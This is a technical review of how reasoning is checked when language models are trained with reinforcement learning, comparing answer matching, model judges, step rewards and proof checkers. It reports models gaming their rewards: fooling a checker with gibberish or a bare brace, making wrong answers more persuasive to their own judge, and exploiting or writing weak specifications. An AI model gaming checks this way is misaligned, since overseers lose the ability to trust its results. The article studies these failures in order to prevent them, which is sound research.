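These numbers depend on how well the judge spots flaws. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at spotting flaws marked by human annotators. In Rao and colleagues' study, model judges also found fewer wrong solutions than human experts did. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, with an F1 score of 0.90 when Mang and colleagues compared it with expert annotations. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are really flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags, and a perfect score is 1. Mang and colleagues' verified figures are therefore more trustworthy than the 26.28%, for which Ye and colleagues give no such comparison.

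Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to four leading models of 2025. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The questions were chosen to elicit flawed reasoning, so the rates should be lower on ordinary problems.

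### Does training make the reasoning worse?

In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, and rewarded it only for right answers. Another model then judged whether each final answer followed from the reasoning before it. In one example, the reasoning arrives at X = −11, but the final answer is 10.

Between steps 60 and 140, the share of all responses whose reasoning didn't match their final answer rose from 6% to 19%. Over the whole run, accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, while right answers with mismatched reasoning rose from 2% to 6% of responses. Not counting those answers as correct, accuracy peaked at about 51% early in training and ended at 47.4%, almost exactly where the untrained model had been. A 3-billion-parameter version started with a higher mismatch rate, which also rose.

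In 19% of responses, the final answer did not follow from the reasoning. Most of these responses were wrong, as only 6% of all responses had a mismatch and a right answer. By the end, roughly one in nine right answers did not follow from the reasoning, compared with more than one in four wrong answers. A model that abandoned its derivation for a different answer was therefore usually wrong, but it was right often enough to earn reward. The judge tested only whether the answer followed from the reasoning, so it would have passed a consistent argument from a false premise.

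Ye and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. After answer-only GRPO on text problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 8% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's right answers on test problems, compared with 26.28% before training. The two audits used different samples, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but nothing suggests that training made the reasoning worse. A model that solves more problems by valid reasoning relies on luck less often. Accuracy barely changed in Jia and colleagues' run, so little of that improvement could offset the lucky answers.

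Reasoning can also be flawless and irrelevant. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether the text a model writes before its answer has any effect on the answer. They used two measures:

- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning off after each token in turn, forced the model to answer, and measured how far the probability of its final answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. The average difference is near zero if the model had effectively settled on the answer before it wrote any reasoning.
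- **Sufficiency.** They deleted the answer from the reasoning and asked GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both replies agree. This is a lenient test, because reasoning can pass it with steps missing.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-only rewards on 40 puzzle-like tasks, such as rotating a matrix or counting bits. The causal importance of the model's reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. The sufficiency of its reasoning fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On one matrix-transformation task, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

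Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer these tasks directly, without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, it matched or slightly beat the model trained to reason, by about 5 percentage points on average. On tasks where either measure was high, the reasoning model was 18 points ahead. In the first group, the reasoning model had learned the task but kept writing reasoning that contributed nothing. An answer-only reward cannot improve that reasoning, because changing it does not change the answer.

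The problem was easy to reduce in this setting. On eight of the worst tasks, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, with the answers left out. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the fine-tuning, and sufficiency at about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50%. Adding either measure to the reward also improved both, without expert examples or a loss of accuracy. A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also scored the reasoning after deleting paraphrases of the question, and the gains held. These results come from small models on short puzzles, where skipping the reasoning is often possible, which may not be true of a long proof.

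### What answer matching still gets right

Answer-only training raises accuracy a great deal. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks, with sixteen attempts per problem, from 23.4% to 49.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 19.5% to 37.2% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Lv and colleagues showed, by rewarding stock phrases, that some of such a gain needs no information about correctness. But luck cannot explain most of the larger model's gain on olympiad problems, where accuracy rose from 19.2% to 45.5% and only 8% of its right answers after training came from flawed solutions.

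The gain depends on the checker recognizing when two answers are equal, which is harder than it sounds. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based matchers on thousands of answers from four math training sets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. Those verdicts agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. When a matcher accepted an answer, the answer was right more than 99% of the time. But the matchers accepted only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. They can miss that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes", or that 0.5π equals 90° in a geometry problem.

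Rule-based matchers therefore almost never accept a wrong final answer, but they reject many correct ones. These wrongful rejections became more common as the models improved, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. On science questions, the matchers accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers.

A language model can recognise equivalent answers that no rule covers. Huang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0% before training, 55.0% after training with rules alone, and 57.3% after training with the combination. Adding the model made training take about a quarter longer.

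Fine-tuning the second checker on examples of good judgements improved its results on every measure in a fixed test set. It accepted 62% of the right answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%. But the fine-tuned checker did worse in training. After about 450 steps, the reward shot up while GPT-4o judged fewer of the same answers correct, and the run eventually collapsed. The model being trained had learned that the checker would accept a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of gibberish.

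To see how widespread the weakness was, Huang and colleagues tested a range of checkers with 13 kinds of fake answer. Asserting that the answer was correct fooled the fine-tuned checker 35% of the time. Larger models were harder to fool on average, but one kind of fake answer still fooled a 72-billion-parameter math model 37.8% of the time. The checker was vulnerable before fine-tuning too, accepting empty symbols 23.6% of the time. The model in training never discovered this, but a stronger one might have.

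The exceptions were checkers that give a yes or no verdict without writing reasoning first. The larger of the two accepted about 1% or less of fake answers of the six main kinds. When Huang and colleagues trained with it, its verdicts stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's for the whole run. Their explanation is that written reasoning gives an attacker more text to steer.

### A judge with no answer key

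All of these checkers compare against a reference answer. Some self-training methods don't use one and instead ask a model whether a solution looks right. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains against its own verdicts.

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and Qwen3 models of several sizes. In each round a model wrote four answers per question, judged each one without a reference answer, and trained on pairs in which it had accepted one answer and rejected the other. Zhou compared the answers with the true ones only to measure accuracy, not for judging or training. Zhou also made the models answer in a format that suppressed reasoning, to keep accuracy low and produce many wrong answers to judge.

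After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its answers on the full test set, up from 72%. Its accuracy was 20%, compared with 21% before. Most of the change was in how it treated wrong answers. On a subset of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose for each of three model sizes:

| Model size | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
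| 4 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 8 billion | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The judge was the same before and after, so the wrong answers had become more persuasive. They were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. On the full test set, the 4-billion-parameter judge's Youden's index J fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so by the end its verdicts barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

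When Zhou instead rewarded matches with the true answer and kept everything else the same, the acceptance rate was not inflated and accuracy rose by about 3 points. The judge, not the training method, therefore caused the inflation.

Other judges also accepted many of the trained model's wrong answers. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to agree, 55% were still accepted. Training against all three together made the problem worse, because the model learned to produce answers that all three accepted.

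The gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small when a model is nearly always right. When Zhou allowed the models to reason, accuracy was 76 to 88% and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Suppressing the reasoning created the problem artificially, but developers would meet it naturally on questions that are too hard for the model. With a Gemma model as both writer and judge, training inflated the judge's pass rate in only three of five runs.

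A judge told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing cut that to 1.2%. Zhou trained a model with rewards from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

Having the judge solve the problem first helps only if it can solve it. The 4-billion-parameter judge solved 93% of these questions, while the same model got 20% when it wrote answers without reasoning. In real self-training, the judge seldom has such an advantage over the model being trained. On programming problems, solving the problem first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The judge's solution in effect becomes the answer key, so an answer based on a false belief that the judge shares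 with the model in training would pass, as the misreading of "at most" did.

### Rewards for each step

The obvious remedy for flawed reasoning is to train a model, called a process reward model, to score each step of a solution. The simplest way to use one is to add the average step score to the reward for the right answer.

Ye and colleagues tried this, and accuracy was lower than with answer matching alone. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% instead of 49.9%, and a small Llama model scored 15.7% instead of 23.6%. The models had learned to write long, repetitive solutions full of safe steps, which raised the average score. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step scores can also favour fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer.

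Both papers respond by limiting the role of the step scores. Ye and colleagues generate more attempts than they need and use the scores only to decide which to discard, ranking attempts with right answers separately from those with wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 51.7%, and the share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell from 8% to 6%. The other paper uses step scores only to rank attempts with right answers against each other and attempts with wrong answers against each other. It reports 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% when only answers are checked.

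Ye and colleagues report that the filter removed 65.88% of the flawed solutions with right answers. But it discarded half of all solutions with right answers, and discarding a random half would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones. At that rate, the flawed share of the kept solutions falls from about 26% to 18%.

Evidence from smaller experiments is limited. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared step rewards, answer rewards and a mix on a model with half a billion parameters, and favoured the mix. But each result comes from one training run and 45 test problems, so the gap of about 10 percentage points between step rewards and answer rewards amounts to four or five problems.

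Jia and colleagues also tried a step scorer on their image model. It kept mismatches from growing but did not improve accuracy, and they suspect that the model's solutions had drifted away from the kind the scorer was trained on. A language model that graded each solution as a whole did better, and one that ranked the right-answer solutions to a problem against one another did best. For example, if four solutions have the right answer and the judge ranks A first, B and C equal, and D last, A's reward rises from 1 to 1.5, D's falls to 0.5, and B and C stay at 1. Wrong answers still get 0. After training with ranking, 54.7% of responses were both right and consistent, compared with 52.3% for separate grading and 47.4% for answer matching alone.

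The rank-based reward also had 38% lower variance over repeated judgements of the same solutions. But the judge received only text, so it could not detect a misread image like the one in the magnet problem, where the reasoning was consistent with a false description.

### Rubrics and whole proofs

Mang and colleagues replaced the answer-matching reward with a rubric score. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote criteria, such as checking the domain before dividing, aimed at the six types of flaw. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned from Gemini's example scores to score solutions from 0 to 10 against those criteria.

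Training against these scores raised the share of 2024 AIME problems with at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, and skipped preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute this rise to longer, more detailed solutions, which have more places where an error can occur.

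The rubric scorer misses many solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Its F1 score for detecting them was 0.69, better than a step scorer (0.38) and a small model given only a description of the flaws (0.55). Of the solutions it gave a full score of 10, 17.6% were flawed, and a longer training run might push the model towards those. The scorer also does not change during training, so it may undervalue valid methods that the model discovers later.

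Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the results, so the 62.6% could partly reflect its preferences. Mang and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. They could not tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from having a strong model as teacher. The method drops any problem on which Gemini's answer differs from the reference, so it excludes problems too hard for Gemini.

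Proof problems have no final answer to match, so the grader has to read the whole solution. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) first trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 9,000 problems with checkable answers. They checked the answers by text matching, then by rules, then with a language model for the cases still unresolved. They then switched to grading with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that reads a complete solution and scores it 1 if it is valid, rigorous and complete, and 0 otherwise. They switched because many olympiad solutions reach the right answer with hidden gaps in the reasoning.

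The resulting model, SU-01, cleared the bronze-medal line at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad on its own. When it could also check and repair its drafts repeatedly, it scored 35 points, enough for gold. Answer matching provided the first stage of its training, so the method can help even when the goal is to write proofs.

Li and colleagues say the proof grader is more expensive than answer matching and more vulnerable to errors by the judge. Before grading, they replace any output that contains stray formatting codes or severe repetition with a harmless placeholder, so the model cannot earn reward by confusing the grader. This blocks gibberish like that which fooled Huang and colleagues' checker, but not a well-written proof with a subtle gap. Their reinforcement learning lasted only 200 steps, whereas the gibberish appeared after about 450 steps in a different set-up, so the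 run gives little evidence about how the grader would hold up under longer training.

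## What changes when a proof checker decides what the model trains on?

A proof assistant rejects a proof with a gap because the proof is unfinished, while a language model that grades proofs, like the one Li and colleagues used, can miss a subtle gap.

### What the software checks

In Lean, a proof is a data structure called a proof term, which records every logical step from the axioms to the conclusion. Most users build proof terms with commands called tactics, each of which changes a displayed list of known facts and remaining goals. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", a user can assume "P and Q", split the goal into Q and P, and prove each from the assumption. The tactics build the proof term in the background, and a small program called the kernel checks it. If the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. Lean also lets users fill a gap with the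 placeholder `sorry`, so a training loop has to reject any proof that contains it. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment that does this after every tactic.

Program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus rely more on automation. They turn a program and its specification into logical claims, called proof obligations, and pass them to an automatic solver. One obligation might be that the program never reads past the end of a list, and another that a loop eventually stops. The programmer adds hints where the solver gets stuck. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. Verification still takes a lot of work, and published projects often contain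 three to ten lines of proof for each line of code.

### One function, tested and proved

Suppose the task is to return the first position of a value in a list, counting from zero, or the length of the list if the value is absent. A programmer might write three tests:

```python
assert first_index([4, 7, 9], 7) == 1
assert first_index([4, 7, 9], 5) == 3
assert first_index([], 5) == 0
```

This Dafny version adapts an example from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, a different team from the one that studied model-written test suites:

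```dafny
method FirstIndex(values: array<int>, target: int)
  returns (pos: int)
  // the specification
  ensures 0 <= pos <= values.Length
  ensures pos < values.Length ==> values[pos] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> values[j] != target
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < values.Length
    // hints for the verifier
    invariant 0 <= pos <= values.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> values[j] != target
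  {
    if values[pos] == target { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` lines are the specification. The result must lie between 0 and the length of the list. If it is less than the length, the target must be at that position. No earlier position may hold the target.

A program that returns the last position of the value passes all three tests. Dafny rejects it because on [7, 4, 7] it would return 2, and the third line rules out any earlier 7. Nobody has to think of that list, since Dafny accepts a program only after proving the three lines for every list. Soundness guarantees only that the program satisfies the lines as written, so if the programmer had left out the third, Dafny would have accepted the last-position program. Tan found that models in training exploit specifications with such gaps, and in *Re:Form* (2025) a model that wrote its own specifications learned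 to write weak ones.

The `invariant` lines show why a verifier can reject correct work. Without running the loop, Dafny checks that each invariant holds before the first pass and that any single pass preserves it. It then uses only the invariants to reason about what the loop has done. Without the second invariant, the program would still be correct, but Dafny would reject it because it could not prove that the target is absent from the earlier positions.

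Ma and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how often a proof checker rejects correct code. They trained a Qwen model to write both code and proof from a specification, and paired it with a second model, specialized in proofs, that replaces the first model's proof hints with its own and leaves the code unchanged. Over 1,589 attempts at problems outside the training set, Dafny accepted 61.9% as written and 72.3% after the second model had tried. In the 165 attempts that make up the difference, the code met its specification and lacked only a working proof, so Dafny had at first rejected at least one in seven of the correct programs.

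### Propose, Solve, Verify

Wilf and colleagues built a loop around Verus in which a model invents its own problems. The pool starts with 274 specifications that an earlier project had translated from Dafny. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, writes ten programs with proofs for every specification in the pool.
2. Verus checks them. The share that passes sets the specification's difficulty label: easy at 80% or more, medium from 20% to 80%, hard below 20% and impossible at zero.
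3. Training starts again from the original solver and uses the verified programs, at most one per specification.
4. A proposer model sees twelve labelled specifications, three of each difficulty, and writes new ones in equal shares of the four difficulties. Verus discards malformed ones, about half of the total, and the rest join the pool.

The loop never trains on solutions written by people. Verus's verdicts determine both what the solver learns from and the proposer's estimate of each problem's difficulty. If the checker accepted wrong solutions, a problem with weak tests would seem easy, so errors would distort the choice of new problems as well as the training data.

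To measure what the checking contributes, Wilf and colleagues ran the loop again and trained on all the attempts, accepted or not. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first try, averaged over five runs:

| Training data | Translated Dafny problems | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified attempts, starting problems only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| All attempts, with invented problems | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
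| Verified attempts, with invented problems | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |

Removing the check cut success by about half on all three benchmarks. Without the check, the loop that invented problems did no better overall than one that practised only on the starting problems. Every method's score in the first column is inflated because the loop started from those problems, but the solver had seen nothing from the other two benchmarks.

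The ablation compares a sound checker with no checker, so it does not measure the advantage of proofs over unit tests. In the full system, 55% of attempts passed on problems meant to be easy and 36% on those meant to be hard, so the unchecked loop probably trained on more failures than successes. Even a test suite that missed some errors would have removed most of the wrong programs, so replacing tests with proofs would probably gain much less than the difference in the table. Training on faulty proofs attached to correct code may also have caused some of the damage, and a test suite would not detect those proofs.

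When Wilf and colleagues raised the number of invented problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000, first-try success rose from 59.5% to 74.3% on the translated problems and from 21.8% to 32.0% on MBPP, but stayed at about 14% on HumanEval. Because Verus is sound, a problem that the solver cannot solve uses computing time but adds nothing to the training data.

### Certified steps in place of lucky answers

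Two experiments on logic puzzles come closer to comparing a checker that accepts some wrong work with a sound one, because they tested formal checking against answer matching on the same kind of problem.

The earlier paper, *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023), used a tool called LogicGuide. Models received puzzles with a list of rules, often about invented creatures, and a statement to judge true or false. The model first translates the rules into the language of Peano, a proof assistant. When the model is about to draw a conclusion, Peano lists everything that follows in one step, and the model can only pick from that list. Each conclusion chosen this way therefore follows from the rules as the model translated them. Translation errors mostly left the model unable to reach a conclusion. It formally derived a wrong answer in only 1.6%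 of solutions.

Poesia and colleagues then ran two rounds of STaR with LLaMA 13B on 200 puzzles, in three versions:

- **Ordinary reasoning, kept if the answer was right.** The model did not meaningfully improve. A guess is right half the time, so much of the kept reasoning was bad.
- **Reasoning with LogicGuide, kept if the answer was right.** Accuracy rose from 72% to 80% after one round. Some kept solutions still contained a few valid steps followed by a guess.
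- **Reasoning with LogicGuide, kept only if the certified steps reached the answer.** Accuracy rose to as much as 86%. Poesia and colleagues put the largest gain from certified training at 17%.

The last two versions used the same tool and differed only in whether the filter removed lucky guesses, so the gap in their results is the clearest evidence that the filter mattered.

The benefit may extend to problems that are hard to formalise. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 of its own correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without LogicGuide on questions from law and business school entrance exams. It answered 52.5% correctly before training, 58.3% after training on solutions written without LogicGuide, and 65% after training on solutions written with it. With so few examples, the solutions' style could explain part of the difference, because those written with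 LogicGuide set out the reasoning in short, explicit steps.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds step checking to reinforcement learning with a method called PRoSFI. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 769 true-or-false logic puzzles. The model writes its reasoning as a series of records, each listing the earlier facts it uses (fewer than five), the logical rule and the new conclusion in formal notation. An automatic prover tests whether each conclusion follows from the listed facts. The model doesn't have to write any proofs, so a small model can manage the format.

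An attempt earns 1.0 if the answer is right and the prover confirms every step, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 if only the format is right, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues compared this with a reward for the final answer, and with a version in which the model had to write Lean proofs alongside its reasoning. They had a large language model judge whether the reasoning behind each right answer was valid. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

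| Reward | Right answers | Right answers with reasoning judged valid | Valid share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.0% | 9.0% | 20% |
| Final answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 24% |
| Lean proofs written by the model | 92.3% | 33.1% | 36% |
| Each step checked | 93.0% | 76.1% | 82% |

Answer-only training nearly doubled accuracy, but about three quarters of the correct answers still rested on faulty reasoning, only a slightly smaller share than before. Ye and colleagues found that flawed reasoning became rarer in mathematics, where lucky guesses are less common than on true-or-false puzzles.

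In the Lean version, the checker was sound but the task was too hard, and only 13.8% of the model's attempts at these puzzles earned full reward. The few proofs that passed were often a single all-purpose command with little connection to the model's written reasoning.

The reward rule explains both results. Suppose that, of eight attempts, one is fully verified, three reach the right answer with a bad step, and four are wrong but in the correct format. Their advantages are about +2.50, +0.04 and −0.66, so the right answers with a bad step get almost no reinforcement. If no attempt is fully verified and four of the eight are right, the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, just as under answer matching. Formal checking therefore changes training only on problems where the model sometimes produces an argument that the prover accepts.

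The gains held on a harder set of puzzles, where models reasoned validly on 11.9% of attempts after answer-only training and 56.1% after training with step checking. The gap was narrower on the largest puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, at 47.9% for answer-only training and 80.9% for step checking.

The soundness figures come from a language model acting as judge, not from the prover. The judge may approve short, labelled steps more readily than a page of prose, which would favour step checking. However, Chen and colleagues found that the prover's verdicts matched the judge's much more closely than answer correctness did. The puzzles' premises were also already in formal notation, so the model did not have to translate them, as it would for most real problems.

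### Partial credit for unfinished proofs

A sound checker gives GRPO nothing to work with when every attempt in a group fails, and proofs make failure more common. Ma and colleagues dealt with this by scoring the verifier's error messages as well as its verdict. Before training, they count how many obligations of each kind a problem has, such as postconditions (the `ensures` lines) and checks that the program stays within its lists. For each kind c, with N obligations and e reported failures, the program's credit is r = max(0, N − e)/N. The score is a weighted average:

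score = sum of (weight × r) / sum of weights

A program that verifies completely gets a bonus of 2, so it scores higher than any partial proof. Suppose a coding problem has three postconditions with weight 1, two safety checks with weight 0.5 and one termination check with weight 0.25. A program that misses one postcondition scores about 0.81, and one that misses all three scores about 0.43. Both would score 0 under a pass-or-fail reward.

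Ma and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with a pass-or-fail reward and with a graded reward, then tested it on Dafny problems outside the training set. When the model had to write both the code and the proof, the pass-or-fail reward raised its success rate from 66.1% to 71.0%, and the graded reward raised it to 93.5%. When the model only had to add hints to existing code, the two rewards gave similar success rates, 75.2% and 76.7%. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own reference solutions did worse than no training, at 53.2% and 60.9% on the two tasks. For every method, Ma and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best test score, which makes all the trained figures somewhat optimistic.

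Both rewards came from the same sound verifier, so soundness alone explains little of the gain. The graded score also gives up some of that soundness. In the search example, the last-position program and the correct program without its second invariant both fail on the third `ensures` line. Because the score is based on failures, it does not show which program needs one more hint and which needs a different algorithm. If no program in a group verifies completely, GRPO may then reinforce a wrong program for coming close. The large bonus limits this, because a completely verified program scores highest whenever the group contains one.

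### Self-training in Lean

Mathematics has the longest record of self-training against a sound checker. In Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), one model acts as both a conjecturer, which invents statements, and a prover, which tries to prove them in Lean. The prover trains on its verified proofs, and the conjecturer trains on earlier conjectures that the prover could barely prove, so the problems get harder as the prover improves. Dong and Ma (2025) report that STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems. The previous best, from expert iteration without new conjectures, was 13.1%.

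Lean checked the proofs in both systems, so the improvement came from a better supply of problems. But the checker is what makes it safe to train on problems the prover can barely solve. Most attempts at these problems fail, so if a checker sometimes accepts wrong proofs, most of the proofs it accepts here will be wrong. A conjecturer trained with such a checker to find "barely solvable" problems would tend to find the ones where the checker makes mistakes.

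Lean can certify that a theorem is true, but not that it is worth training on. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, note that conjecturers in practice drift towards artificially complicated theorems of no fundamental interest. They show that the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially if theorems are well connected to one another, and propose a way to keep the conjectures diverse. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the conjecturer for problems that would move the prover in the same direction as a verified proof of a related theorem.

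For AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's 2024 system, Hubert and colleagues had a Gemini model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof then tried to either prove or disprove each statement, with the choice made at random, and learned from whatever Lean confirmed.

Many of the translations must have been wrong, but this does little harm in training. A wrong answer key rewards wrong work, as Zhu and Kang found, whereas a mistranslated statement only gives the system a different problem. Any proof or disproof that Lean accepts is still correct reasoning about that problem, and even a false statement gives the system something to disprove.

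This loop took about 80,000 days on Google's TPU chips. Success on test problems that AlphaProof had never seen rose throughout. For its hardest targets, AlphaProof also generates variants of the problem and trains on those before trying again. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, its success rate was 43.7% after 12 hours of search per problem, and training on variants raised this to 58.3%, using 500 chip-days per problem.

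At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, and with a separate geometry system it reached a silver-medal score. People wrote the formal statements by hand. Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as all the functions with some property. Gemini guessed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones, then had to prove that the remaining answer was complete. The model that Mang and colleagues trained on final answers got full reward for guessing a pair of functions without proving that the pair was complete.

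Computer-checked proofs have since gone far beyond contest problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for human readers. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed the proof the next day. Community members checked that the code compiled and proved the stated theorem, that the formal statement matched the original hypothesis, and that the proof did not rely on a kernel bug. Their announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), expressed "full confidence" in the result.

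Nobody could have graded a proof of that length by reading it. A self-training loop that relies on a human or a model to judge arguments can learn only from arguments the judge can follow. Checking proofs with Lean's kernel removes this limit.

### Tests and proofs on the same tasks

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on the same programming tasks twice, once with unit tests as the checker and once with a verifier. Wilf and colleagues compared verification with no verification, and Ma and colleagues compared two rewards from the same verifier. The logic puzzles provide a direct comparison, but with answer matching rather than unit tests, and on true-or-false questions, where answer matching is weakest.

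Ma and colleagues ran a further experiment on real bug reports. The agent had to submit both a patch to the project and a separate program, with a proof, that captured the behaviour the bug report called for. The project's hidden tests graded the patch, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, checked the proof. With help from the proof specialist, the share of bugs fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5% over training. Without that help, it rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, a change that could be noise. Every run used both tests and proofs, so the results don't show what either contributed alone.

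Before training, the agent completed the proof in 76.1% of attempts but fixed the bug in only 59.6%. So in at least 16.5% of attempts, it had a valid proof and a patch that failed the tests. This could happen because the proof was about the separate program, and nothing forced the patch to behave the same way.

Zhang's result suggests that a paired experiment on short functions might find little difference, since much stricter tests barely improved Qwen's score on unseen tasks and a proof would be a still stricter check. The difference should be larger on hard problems and over many rounds of training on the same tasks. But models also have the most trouble writing proofs for hard problems, so the verifier would reject more correct programs there.

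A small experiment comparing tests with a verifier as the training reward could use existing problems. Wilf and colleagues used 78 MBPP problems and 85 HumanEval functions that other researchers had rewritten with formal specifications, and both benchmarks come with ordinary tests. For a fair comparison, the model would have to write programs with proofs in both runs, with one run rewarded for passing the tests and the other for passing the verifier. Otherwise the results would mix the effect of the checker with the difficulty of learning to write proofs.

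## What can still go wrong when the checker is sound?

Soundness is no protection against a specification that fails to capture what its author wanted. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order:

```dafny
method Sort(values: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
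{
  result := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the program always meets the specification, and a training loop would give it full reward. The obvious repairs can leave gaps too. For the input [2, 1, 2], the right output is [1, 2, 2], but looser specifications accept other outputs as well:

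| Specification | [ ] | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ascending order, same length, same distinct values | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Ascending order, each value as often as in the input | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

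Only the last specification describes sorting. The third is inadequate only for lists with repeated values, the case that the model missed in the second-largest example. A proof checker can therefore systematically accept work that fails the intended task.

### Mistranslated theorems

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem, which a person or a model has to translate from ordinary language into Lean. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives two faulty translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The first leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. This makes the statement false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum, so every attempt to prove it is wasted. The second swaps the order of two phrases, so it requires only that for each point y there is some point x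 where the function is at least as large as at y, which is trivially true because x can be y. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning of the original.

A third kind of fault makes a statement vacuously true because its assumptions contradict one another, so any conclusion follows. One problem in the CombiBench benchmark assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than N. In Lean, every sequence counts as having period 0, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption.

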